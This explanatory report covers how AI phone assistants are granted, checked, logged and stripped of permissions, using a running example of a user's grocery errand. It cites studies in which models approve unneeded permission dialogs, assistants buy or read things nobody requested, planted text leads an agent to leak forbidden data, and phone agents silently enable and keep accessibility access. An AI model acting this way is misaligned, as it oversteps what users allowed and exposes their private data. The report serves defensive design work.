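A real request may still come from someone other than Mara. Android keeps a separate access history for each user profile, according to *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*. That helps if every person has a profile, but not if Mara's son picks up her unlocked phone. Some assistants built around one user have also mistaken a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for that user, which let the speaker change a request or reach the user's information. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in its review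 of 58 studies of such assistants.

The name "Mara" in the record may therefore mean only "someone near Mara's phone". A better record would include how the phone identified the speaker, for example by a fingerprint moments earlier, a voice match or just an unlocked screen. The decision point could then require a fingerprint before accepting her name as proof of authority for a purchase.

Different users' data can also get mixed up in the cloud. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which two users ran the same application in separate sessions, but both sessions shared a store of temporary data that didn't distinguish between the users. If Mara's sub-agent worked this way, another customer's shopping list could influence her order without the record showing any hand-over.

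### Protecting the log and the user's privacy

In e Foundation's copy of the 2025 code, Android adds the row to the access history after the function has succeeded or failed. If it can't add the row, it only writes an error to a technical log, so an action can take effect without appearing in Mara's history. AADP avoids this gap because its decision point saves each permission before sending it.

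Liao's code also has functions to delete entries older than a set age, all entries that involve one app, or the entire history. If Android deletes an app's entries when the user uninstalls it, Mara would erase the evidence against a misbehaving assistant by removing it. *Add AppFunctionAccessHistoryProvider* restricts reading and clearing the history to programs with a special permission for managing access. That keeps an ordinary assistant out, but it doesn't make the history tamper-evident, meaning that any later change would be visible. A deletion leaves a gap in the row numbers, but an edit to an existing row leaves no trace.

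A hash chain would make such changes detectable. For each new entry r, the phone computes a code from that entry and the previous code:

hn = H(hn−1, rn)

If someone changes the price in an old entry, its code and all the codes after it change. An attacker who controls the phone could recalculate the entire hash chain, so the phone must keep a copy of the latest code elsewhere, perhaps in a security chip or on another of Mara's devices. A match with that copy shows only that nobody changed an entry after the phone wrote it. If the assistant falsely declared a user query, the chain preserves the false declaration. Evidence from outside the phone, such as the shop's order confirmation, can help expose it.

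The more useful the log is, the more it reveals about Mara. To explain a disputed action, it has to include details such as the recipient, the text of the message and the contents of the basket. Over a year, it would become a detailed record of her purchases and conversations. Android's sparse history avoids much of this exposure, though even a row showing that her assistant opened a clinic's app at two in the morning could be sensitive.

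One compromise is to store a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves, as in a sample configuration by Tripathi and colleagues. Mara could then prove that a particular order matched the entry, but nobody could read the order from the log. But a plain hash is too weak for short values. A computer can try all 6,001 possible totals from 0.00 to 60.00 euros almost instantly. Including a secret key in the hash would prevent this, provided the key never leaves the phone.

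Hashes alone don't help Mara understand an unfamiliar charge. The phone could keep the readable details for a limited time, for example until she can no longer return the goods, and then delete everything except the hashes. If it computes the hash chain from those hashes, the chain remains valid after the details are gone.

If the phone passed the complete chain to every app, the shop would learn which assistant and sub-agent Mara uses. Android 17 now withholds even the assistant's name from the target app. The phone can instead store the chain without sharing it and give the shop a random reference number for the order. In a dispute, Mara can use that number to find the entry and choose which parts to disclose.

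## What should the user be asked to agree to, and when?

The record of Mara's grocery order shows only one approval, her confirmation of 54.00 euros at 18:09. But she had switched the assistant on months earlier, had let it use the shop's app at some point, and had asked for the groceries at 18:02. People call all of these consent, but they authorise different things.

### Four kinds of agreement

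| Agreement | What it can authorise | What it can't authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the assistant on | Taking requests and proposing actions | Any action in another app |
| Granting it an app | Using the shop's app when a task needs it | An order that no task calls for |
| Approving a task | One order of up to 60 euros at this shop and one message to Sam | A second order, a higher total or another recipient |
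| Confirming an action | This order at this price, once | The next order, even an identical one |

Giving an app permission is easy to confuse with approving a task. Android's dialogs mostly cover permissions for apps, so a user can't use them to allow a message to Sam without also allowing one to a stranger.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant. They want the agent to look for a plan that fits its current grant before it asks for more. For example, suppose Mara's assistant has to find out when her groceries arrive. It could ask to read all her messages, or it could wait for a notification from the shop's app, which it already has permission to use. If it does ask for the messages, it should tell her about the less intrusive option in the request. Zhou and Zhang also suggest that the agent first explore with limited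 access and then request what its chosen plan needs. Otherwise Mara would have to agree at the start to everything the errand might require.

A user's agreement is not necessarily consent in the legal sense. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of six grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A device permission is a technical setting that controls whether software on the phone can access the data.

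A phone permission and a legal basis for using data can each exist without the other. If Mara taps "Allow" on a dialog that mentions only her contacts, the assistant can read them, but its developer doesn't have her valid consent to train a model on them because nobody told her about that purpose. Conversely, the shop needs her address to deliver the groceries and can rely on its contract with her instead of consent, but her phone can still withhold the address.

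### What people do with prompts

Android's first permission screens appeared at installation and listed everything an app might access. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. In 2015 Android switched to asking when an app first needs a resource. That year Primal Wijesekera and colleagues published a field study of 36 people using the older system. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one access, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the accesses.

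Prompts from AI agents have the same problem. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 user reports about agents that handle files. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted without prompting the user, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involved both). For instance, a prompt to run a script may show its name but not its code. Prompts without context leave the user "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

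Users often approve actions they didn't ask for, even when the prompts are clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time, although each prompt described the action in plain language. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, because a traveller might welcome insurance she hadn't thought of. But prompting users at every step doesn't seem to keep an assistant to its task.

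### Can software predict the answers?

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) argues that neither of Android's methods, asking at installation or asking at the moment of use, suits an agent. Nobody knows at installation what the agent will need, and asking at the moment of use could mean many questions for one request. The paper proposes software that learns from a user's earlier answers and then decides for her.

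Wu and colleagues studied how 205 people in the United States answer permission requests. Each participant considered 20 scenarios in which an assistant would share data with a tool, and chose "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". Five of the scenarios included data the tool didn't need, and every question came with a warning that this might happen.

Participants shared too much far more often than too little. Only 3.0% never shared unnecessary data, and 90% shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed the data were necessary, and still did so about 38% of the time when they recognised that the data were not. They were more careful with sensitive information, and withheld social security numbers in 46.3% of the cases where the task needed them.

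The predictor combines two methods. A language model receives the user's earlier decisions and some facts about her, such as her age group and trust in AI. A second system finds participants who answered similarly and suggests what she would probably choose. Wu and colleagues tested the combination on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants.

| Test | Share of requests decided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
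| No earlier decisions from this user | 100% | 66.9% |
| Decisions from one to four earlier scenarios | 100% | 77.7% |
| All available earlier decisions | 100% | 85.1% |
| The same, but only high-confidence predictions | 25.9% | 94.4% |

Participants allowed 69.3% of the requests in this data set, so a program that allowed everything would have scored higher than the predictor did without a history. But it would have shared everything people wanted to withhold. With all the available history, the predictor allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused and refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed. That is about 5 unwanted disclosures and 10 unnecessary refusals per 100 requests. If the predictor decides only when it is confident, it settles 26 of the 100, gets one or two of them wrong, and leaves the other 74 to the user.

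Some of its weakest results concern data that Mara's errand needs. Accuracy was 76.4% for requests from a text-messaging tool and 59.1% for payment details, where the predictor refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. The test also covered only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out more than half of participants' choices, probably including the harder cases. And the predictor estimates what a person would answer, regardless of what the task needs, so if Mara tends to share too much, an accurate prediction will also allow too much sharing.

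### When the assistant answers the dialog

An assistant that operates the screen can run into permission dialogs during a task. Suppose Mara asks hers to set an alarm, and the clock app requests microphone access so she can stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without it. If the assistant taps "Allow" to dismiss the dialog, the clock app keeps that access until someone revokes it.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests how GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite handle such dialogs. The researchers took 67 tasks in five Android apps and inserted an imitation permission dialog at the third step. They ran each task in four versions with each model, for 1,072 trials in total. In one version, the task needed the permission. In the other three, the permission was a minor convenience, had little to do with the task, or carried an excessive privacy risk.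 Three independent experts checked this classification. The models' basic instructions didn't mention permissions.

| Model | Needed permissions allowed | Unneeded permissions allowed | Needed, with strict instructions | Unneeded, with strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
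| GPT | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

The strict instructions were to identify the task and deny any permission it didn't strictly need. With them, the models allowed almost no unneeded permissions but also refused many that the tasks required. A gentler one-sentence reminder worked better for Gemini, which still allowed 94.0% of the needed permissions and only 22.7% of the others. With the same reminder, the share of needed permissions that GPT allowed fell to 34.9%.

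The models' answers also depended more than they should have on whether the app named in the dialog matched the task. During a calendar task, the four models together allowed 26 of 32 requests when the dialog named the calendar app, and none of 32 when an otherwise identical dialog named a music app. In another experiment, the calendar app asked for contacts in order to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The models allowed this in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. One of Gemini's written reasoning traces calls the request "a bit odd" and then concludes that the task can't go on without it, though such traces may not show how a model really reached its decision.

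These are not the latest models, and newer ones may do better. Real dialogs could also produce different results from imitations. But even a much better model shouldn't make the final decision on its own limits. A permission dialog restrains the assistant only if the assistant can't answer it, because a planted instruction that takes over the assistant would also control its answers.

Android's Computer Control already keeps the system's permission dialogs out of the assistant's reach. Accessibility services are a greater risk, since malware has long used them to approve its own requests. The phone should therefore ignore simulated taps on any dialog that limits the assistant and accept only a physical touch or, for riskier actions, a fingerprint. If Mara isn't there to answer, the errand can pause or go on without the permission. Apps also ask for consent on screens they draw themselves,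 as when the shop asks to share her location with advertisers. Android can't reliably tell these from any other screen, so the decision point has to treat tapping "Agree" as an action that may disclose data.

### A rule for when to ask

The decision point should first reject whatever breaks Mara's limits or falls outside her grants, without asking her. For the remaining actions, it could ask if at least one of these conditions holds:

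- **Reversibility:** Mara couldn't undo the action without someone else's cooperation.
- **Cost:** it would spend money or commit her to spending it.
- **Disclosure:** it would give personal data to someone who doesn't already have them.
- **Novelty:** it would be the assistant's first use of this app, recipient or kind of action.

The rule has one exception, which keeps the number of questions tolerable. If an action spends no money and Mara's request already fixed its recipient and content, the request counts as her answer. The message to Sam qualifies. The order doesn't, because she left the replacement coffee and the final price open. Nobody has tested this exact rule, but the questions it would produce are easy to count. Suppose the errand takes forty actions and Mara has used the assistant for groceries before.

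| Part of the errand | Actions | Result of the rule | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the shop's app and last week's order | 2 | Nothing changes | 0 |
| Search for products and compare them | 24 | Nothing changes | 0 |
| Put eleven items in the basket | 11 | The assistant can remove them again | 0 |
| Order for 54.00 euros | 1 | Costs money and is hard to undo | 1 |
| Look up Sam's number | 1 | Her request covers it | 0 |
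| Tell Sam that the groceries have arrived | 1 | Her request covers it | 0 |

If Mara had to approve every step, she would answer forty questions instead of one. Participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action took about 7.9 seconds for each, so forty approvals would take her more than five minutes. Under the rule, her first errand would add up to three questions, about the shop's app, the messaging app and the cloud sub-agent that receives her shopping list. The phone can show these on one screen before the work begins. If she shops this way every week, she would answer up to 55 questions in the first year under the rule, compared with 2,080 if she approved every step.

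The count is right only if the phone can identify what each action does. With screen automation it sometimes can't, and it would have to treat every unidentified tap as possibly irreversible. Five such taps would raise the number of questions from one to six.

If the assistant asks Mara only at the checkout, she also discovers mistakes late. If each of an errand's forty actions has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about a third of errands will contain an error by the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as filling an online shopping cart with pizza ingredients. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total time spent confirming, finding errors and redoing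 work. Of 48 participants who tried it, 81% preferred the intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

Those checks are for catching mistakes and don't give the assistant any authority. Mara's phone could show her the half-full basket and carry on unless she objects. That would save time when something has gone wrong, and she could ignore it when she is busy.

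### What a good confirmation shows

The one remaining question needs to give the user enough information to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

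They had 80 volunteers judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four confirmation screens.

| Confirmation screen | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
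| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, and arranging it well seemed to help further. After adjustment, the gap between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no difference. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions, so a confirmation can back up Mara's limits but shouldn't replace them.

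The best screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, states its combined effect in one sentence and links that sentence to the evidence. For Mara's order, it could look like this:

- **You asked for:** last week's groceries, at most 60 euros
- **This will:** order eleven items from the shop for 54.00 euros
- **Delivered to:** your home address
- **Changed from last week:** a different coffee
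- **Buttons:** "Order for 54.00 euros" and "Don't order"

The phone has to write this text from the order itself, because if the assistant wrote it, a planted instruction could change the wording along with the action. When the assistant fills the basket by tapping, the phone may have to take the figures from the shop's screen, which makes them less certain.

Her tap must then count only for the order on the screen. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe how to achieve this for actions that need a password or key. An intermediary called the custodian keeps the credential, and the procedure has four steps:

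1. The assistant proposes an operation *o*, which specifies the action, its target and limits, who may carry it out, when the approval expires and how many times it can take effect.
2. The custodian adds a random number *r* that works only once.
3. Software that the user trusts displays *o* in full. If she agrees, her device signs the code *b* = H(label, *r*, H(*o*)), where H is a hash and the fixed label stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose.
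4. The custodian computes *b* again from the operation it has received. It acts only if the signature matches.

The guarantee holds only if the screen shows everything that *o* contains and if nothing outside *o* affects the result. A tap usually breaks the second condition because it doesn't fix the price, so the approval fails if the price changes afterwards, as with Muruaga's fingerprints.

European payment rules already require something similar. When a bank has to authenticate an online payment, the customer must approve the specific amount and payee. Yu and colleagues regard such procedures as the closest precedent for theirs. Mara's bank may therefore ask her, in its own app, to approve paying the shop 54.00 euros. This helps even if the phone's check has failed, but the bank has no record of the basket or her 60-euro limit. She may also have to confirm the same purchase twice, which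 is another reason to keep other prompts rare.

### Standing permissions and learned preferences

If Mara wants milk every Monday, she shouldn't have to confirm it each time. Yu and colleagues let an approval cover several operations on one screen, or unlimited repeats until it expires, which they intend for low-risk patterns such as reading an inbox. Zhou and Zhang would let an approval cover later calls that carry out the same decision, as long as its conditions still hold.

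Yan's experiment is a reason not to expect too much from this. Besides the group that decided on every action, there was a group for whom a language model screened the actions, and they answered only the questions it passed on. Another group set four standing rules in advance, for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and could set each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
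|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142.1 s |
| Model screens the actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120.0 s |
| Four standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 128.8 s |

The standing rules reduced the number of prompts but blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. The experiment can't show why, but participants may have relaxed because they had already set rules. People with real money at stake might behave differently. Participants who set rules felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

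The categories were also very broad. A rule of "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested, and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. But the breadth of the categories explains only part of the result. The user had requested none of the private-data actions in the simulated day, so "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". All 23 were then asked to approve reading private messages, and 17 did.

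If the assistant learned from Mara's behaviour, she wouldn't have to write rules. The case for this is that people are fairly consistent, at least within one area of life. In the study by Wu and colleagues, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, but only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel.

It is hard to know what a tap on "Allow" means. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people may keep approving out of habit or tiredness, without trusting the agent any more than before. Software that learns Mara's preferences from her taps could therefore count approvals she gave because she was tired as preferences. It would also count her approval of something an attacker had planted as evidence that she likes such things.

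Yan suggests that after several similar decisions, the phone could propose a narrow rule that takes effect only if the user confirms it. After Mara has approved a few delivery messages to Sam, the phone could offer to stop asking about those, while messages to anyone new would still need her approval. This rule is specific enough for her to judge, but it should have an end date because she may forget it exists. For actions she can easily undo, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would suit moving a calendar entry but not placing an order.

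Predictions need no such confirmation if all they can do is turn an "allow" into a question for Mara.

### People who never agreed

The assistant handles other people's information as well as Mara's. Chen and colleagues call someone a non-user if they don't operate the assistant but become involved anyway, for example because it processes information about them or a microphone picks up their voice. Sam is a non-user, and so are the four hundred people in Mara's contacts and everyone who messages her.

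Mara can let the assistant read her messages, but she can't consent on Sam's behalf. Suppose Sam writes to her that he is waiting for test results. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which Hossain and colleagues apply to agents, is that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. Sam chose to tell Mara, so if the assistant sends his message to a cloud model while looking for a delivery time, that flow doesn't fit, even though Mara has tapped "Allow".

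The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it hardly restricts Mara, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant. That company needs its own legal ground for processing Sam's message, and Mara can't consent for him by accepting a prompt on her phone. The company may instead rely on its legitimate interests, but it must weigh them against Sam's interests and rights. The GDPR gives health information additional protection.

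Asking every sender for permission would be impractical, and most would never see the question. The phone can protect them better by limiting what the assistant reads. To learn about the delivery, the assistant needs the shop's notifications, not Mara's conversations. If a task does require a conversation, software on the phone could send only the relevant line to the cloud. The disclosure condition in the rule for asking should also cover other people's data. Otherwise Mara's phone would ask her before revealing her own address but not before revealing Sam's.

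Sam also has an interest in knowing whether Mara or her assistant sent him the message about the groceries. If it looks as though Mara typed it, he may reply with something he would tell only her, and the assistant may read the reply. A short label saying that her assistant sent the message would let him decide what to write back.

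## What must happen when the user withdraws permission?

At 18:10, a minute after confirming the 54-euro order, Mara reads that her assistant's developer has had a data breach, and she switches the assistant off. The switch only changes a record on her phone, though she expects it to stop everything. The shop already has her order, the sub-agent in the cloud has her shopping list and a valid token, and a message to Sam is waiting for the delivery.

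### What one switch has to reach

| Part of the errand | How to stop it | What nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stored grant | The decision point marks it as withdrawn and denies new proposals | Actions it has already allowed |
| Live credentials | The issuer cancels them, or they expire | Requests that a service has already accepted |
| Running session | The phone closes the virtual display and asks the target app to abort any function in progress | Taps and calls that have already taken effect |
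| Scheduled tasks | The scheduler deletes them, or checks the grant again when they are due | Tasks that have already run |
| Sub-agents | The phone notifies the companies that run them, and target apps refuse their requests | Work they have finished |
| Copied data | Whoever holds the copies deletes them | Anything a person has read or a company has passed on |

The grant is the easiest part to withdraw because it is on Mara's phone, but the phone should keep the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an agent four possible states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that withdrawing its authority doesn't erase the evidence of what it did. Mara could suspend her assistant until she knows more about the breach and retire it later. According to the same paper, some events, such as a finished task, a changed model or a detected prompt injection,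 should also end an agent's authority automatically.

A scheduled task that carries its own copy of the permission can run long after Mara has switched the assistant off. The task should instead refer to the grant, and the phone should look it up when the task is due. The grant also needs a new version number each time she switches the assistant back on. Otherwise, her instruction from March to buy milk every Monday could resume without her noticing.

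Credentials often depend on one another. MiniScope, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, cancels every session token that depends on a withdrawn authorisation. Even then, some work may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a remote service acknowledges the cancellation, the issuer revokes the token and the program on the user's side exits, but a remote worker can still act on a message that a queue accepted earlier. The common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another treat cancellation as a request, which the other side tries to carry out but doesn't guarantee.

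Zhu and Wang's remedy has two steps. First, in what they call the cut, the system that issues authority moves to a new version number and issues nothing more under the old one. Then every service where an action could take effect puts up a fence, meaning it refuses requests with the old number. In their tests, an already scheduled action went through in both runs with only a cancellation, and in the one run with a cut but no fence. With both steps in place, the fence stopped the action in both runs. The fence also held after a restart and against a program working from outdated information. The 17 test cases used no outside services and replaced real effects with harmless records, so they support the logic but don't show that real shops would install such a fence.

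Their system reports that everything has stopped, that something is still active, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. It never treats a missing reply as proof that everything has stopped. Mara's settings screen should follow the same rule. If the company running her sub-agent hasn't answered, the screen should read "Off on this phone, waiting for one service" instead of "Off".

Copied data is the hardest part of withdrawing permission, because the user may not know where the copies are. One example is the Doubao phone, which ByteDance developed with the manufacturer ZTE around its own assistant. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) cites an industry expert who said that the phone uploads screen images for each step of a task that needs planning, but that the servers neither store them nor use them for training. The assistant's memory of the user's preferences is off by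 default and stays on the device. Yet one user's video showed a bank balance on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. Withdrawing permission on the phone would need to take effect on those devices too.

### Expiry or a check at every use

Suppose the issuer creates the sub-agent's token at 18:08, valid for 10 minutes, and Mara switches the assistant off at 18:10. If services check only the expiry time, the sub-agent can keep using the token until 18:18. At five actions a minute, it could take 40 actions in the 8 minutes after she withdrew permission.

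*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the number of unauthorised actions as the rate of actions multiplied by the token's lifetime. This is the worst case, in which the user revokes a token just after the issuer creates it. For Mara's sub-agent it would be 50. If news of the revocation takes time to reach the issuer, the issuer may renew the token in the meantime, so the delay adds to the total:

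*N* ≤ *v* × (*L* + *d*)

Here *v* is the number of actions per minute, *L* the token's lifetime and *d* the delay. With a delay of two minutes, the limit rises to 60 actions.

A shorter token lifetime reduces the exposure. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last five minutes, which would have cut Mara's 8 minutes to 3. But the agent then has to renew its token more often, and each renewal slows it down.

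Alternatively, the service can check with the issuer every time an agent uses a token. The token then stops working as soon as the issuer learns of the revocation. But the check adds a network request to every action and reveals to the issuer when and where Mara's agents are active. If the shop can't reach the issuer, it must either refuse legitimate orders or accept tokens that Mara may have revoked.

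Limiting the number of times a token can be used avoids some of this trade-off. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends such limits because agents act too fast for time-based expiry alone to work well. If Mara's token is valid for one order of at most 60 euros, the sub-agent can't place a second order during the remaining 8 minutes. The limit is less useful for searching the catalogue, which may take dozens of requests. A sensible mix for the errand would be short-lived tokens for searches and a single-use token with a live check for the order.

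These figures change if the phone loses its connection. Suppose Mara's phone has no signal from 18:09 to 18:30, and she switches the assistant off at 18:10. Everything running on the phone can stop immediately. The sub-agent in the cloud doesn't need her phone's connection, so what it can still do depends on who renews its token.

| Arrangement | Last moment the sub-agent can act |
|---|---|
| Only Mara's phone can renew the token | 18:18 |
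| A cloud service renews it, and services check it at every use | 18:30 |
| A cloud service renews it, and services check only the expiry time | 18:38 |

In the last case, the cloud service renews the token at 18:18 and again at 18:28, two minutes before it receives notice that Mara has switched the assistant off. Letting only the phone renew tokens is safest, but any loss of signal would then soon stop the sub-agent, even when Mara wants it to continue. She might accept these interruptions for purchases and messages but not for a long search.

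If Mara loses her phone and revokes the assistant's permission from a laptop, the phone can't receive the revocation while it is offline. The assistant on it could still read local data and prepare messages to send later. When the phone reconnects, it should therefore fetch any revocations before it sends anything from its queue.

Long chains of delegation make revocation harder, because the issuer of a macaroon or similar token may not know which agents hold it. The OpenID Foundation's paper calls revocation down such chains a "largely unsolved" problem. It points to the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets services notify one another of security events almost immediately. The framework helps only with companies that have joined it.

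### When a sub-agent has another source of authority

Stopping every sub-agent in a chain can also interrupt work the user still wants, because several assistants may share a sub-agent. Suppose Mara uses a grocery agent and a travel agent, and both rely on the same price agent to compare prices. The price agent passes some of this work to another company's review agent. Mara then decides to stop the grocery agent from using the price agent.

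Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat these hand-overs as a graph, with an arrow, or edge, from each agent to the one it passes work to. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, which here is Mara. If *G* is the graph and *e* the withdrawn hand-over, the agents that lose their authority are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

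"Reach" means all the agents that some path leads to, and the backslash means "except". In Mara's case the result contains no agents, because a path through the travel agent still leads to the price agent and the review agent. These two should stop working on the groceries but can go on comparing flights.

Two simpler methods get this wrong. One, a cascade, stops everything below the withdrawn hand-over, so Mara's flight search would fail too. The other lets each company stop only its own agents. If Mara had no travel agent, it would stop the price agent but miss the review agent at the other company.

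Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 320 of the withdrawals, the affected agent had another source of authority. VERA always kept that agent active, while the cascade always stopped it. In a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, 880 should have stopped an agent at another company, and the company-by-company method failed in all 880. These workflows ran on real agent software, but Liu and colleagues designed them, so the figures don't show how often such sharing occurs in practice.

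After the data breach, Mara wants everything stopped, and a careless version of the rule could fail her. Suppose the phone calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, using the original graph:

- Without her grant to the grocery agent, only the grocery agent loses its authority, because the price agent still has a path through the travel agent.
- Without her grant to the travel agent, only the travel agent loses its authority, because the price agent still has a path through the grocery agent.

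If the phone combines these two results, the price agent and the review agent keep running without anyone's authorization. The phone has to remove both grants from the graph first and then calculate which agents it can still reach, which in this case is none. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

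If Sam also uses the price agent, it should keep working for him, but his permission gives it no right to finish Mara's errand. Zhu and Wang therefore let shared work continue only after the system has explicitly moved it to another authority that is sufficient by itself. Mara may also have forgotten a standing instruction that still gives an agent permission, so "stop everything" should remove every grant that starts with her, not just those for the agents she remembers.

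If the breach had happened at the price agent's company, a second path would be no reason to keep using the agent. Liu and colleagues accept that stopping an agent outright is right in cases such as a stolen key. Mara would need separate commands for ending one hand-over, blocking one agent everywhere and stopping everything. VERA determines only which agents should lose authority and leaves notifying them to other systems.

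### What Android offers today

The assistant controls some of Android's ways to stop an action. When an assistant calls a function, it can keep a cancellation signal and use it later to ask to end the call. Android forwards the request to the target app, whose own code has to respond. *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control* also shows that Android passes on only the target app's first answer. If the shop's app reports a cancellation and then places the order anyway, the assistant won't receive a second message reporting the order.

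An assistant can also give up its own access to a target app, for example after each task, but Mara can't rely on that once she distrusts the assistant. She has to block its access in the settings, which prevents new calls. Her change may not stop a call already in progress, because the assistant making the call controls the cancellation signal. A function can also return access to files along with its result, and turning off the assistant's permission has to end that access as well.

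With screen automation, Mara can take over the session herself. This is the most direct control she has, because she can see the shop's app and decide what to do next. But taking over stops only the task on the screen, not a cloud sub-agent or next Monday's milk order.

Mara has to know what has been active before she can decide what to switch off. In May 2026, Google announced that Android's Privacy Dashboard would soon show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used, according to Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* (2026). 9to5Google describes an activity monitor for assistants that arrived with Android 17 and became "AI assistant activity" in a later test version. At the end of August, however, Android Authority still described the overhauled dashboard as unreleased. A 24-hour list would help Mara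 notice an assistant that is active when it shouldn't be, but it would be little help with an unfamiliar charge on a card statement three weeks later.

Android's "Agents" page, under the privacy controls, would be a natural place for an off switch. It appeared on 31 August in the fourth beta of Android 17 QPR2 but didn't yet list any agents. It is unclear whether the stable release that Bonggolto reported in November included the page.

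An assistant can also keep its access after a task ends. Sacks recounts that the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank affiliated with a media group, examined six smartphones with AI agents and found that the agents turned on accessibility access without notifying the user. This exposed even bank card passwords and chats. Some phones turned the access off when the task ended, but others left it on after using it to hail a ride with the Didi app.

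If the assistant keeps its accessibility access after the ride is over, it can still read the user's next banking session. An attacker could exploit this access by planting an instruction for the assistant or taking control of it. The operating system could prevent this by limiting accessibility access to one task and ending it itself, as Android does with Computer Control sessions. Until then, a user who switches off the assistant should also check the phone's accessibility settings, because the assistant's "off" button may not change them.

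### The order Mara has already paid for

A user can stop an errand at any stage. The important boundary is the "commit point" (Khan, 2026, *Stop Means Stop*), after which a tool can no longer take back an action by itself. In all six agent frameworks Khan tested, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The phone therefore has to check how far the errand actually got.

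| State of the errand | What the phone should do |
|---|---|
| The basket is half full | Stop and leave the basket as it is |
| Mara has confirmed, but the phone hasn't sent the order | Stop and cancel her confirmation |
| The phone has sent the order, but the shop hasn't replied | Block any retry and ask the shop what happened |
| Mara has paid, but the shop still needs a delivery time | Give Mara the screen so that she can finish |
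| The shop has accepted the paid order | Leave the order alone and show her how to cancel it |
| The message to Sam is waiting | Cancel it and tell Mara |

Mara's order is in the second-to-last state. The phone can show her the order, the price and a link to the shop's cancellation page rather than cancel automatically, because she withdrew her trust in the assistant but may still want the groceries. Cancelling is also a new action with its own consequences, such as a fee or leaving her without food, and the assistant no longer has the authority to take it.

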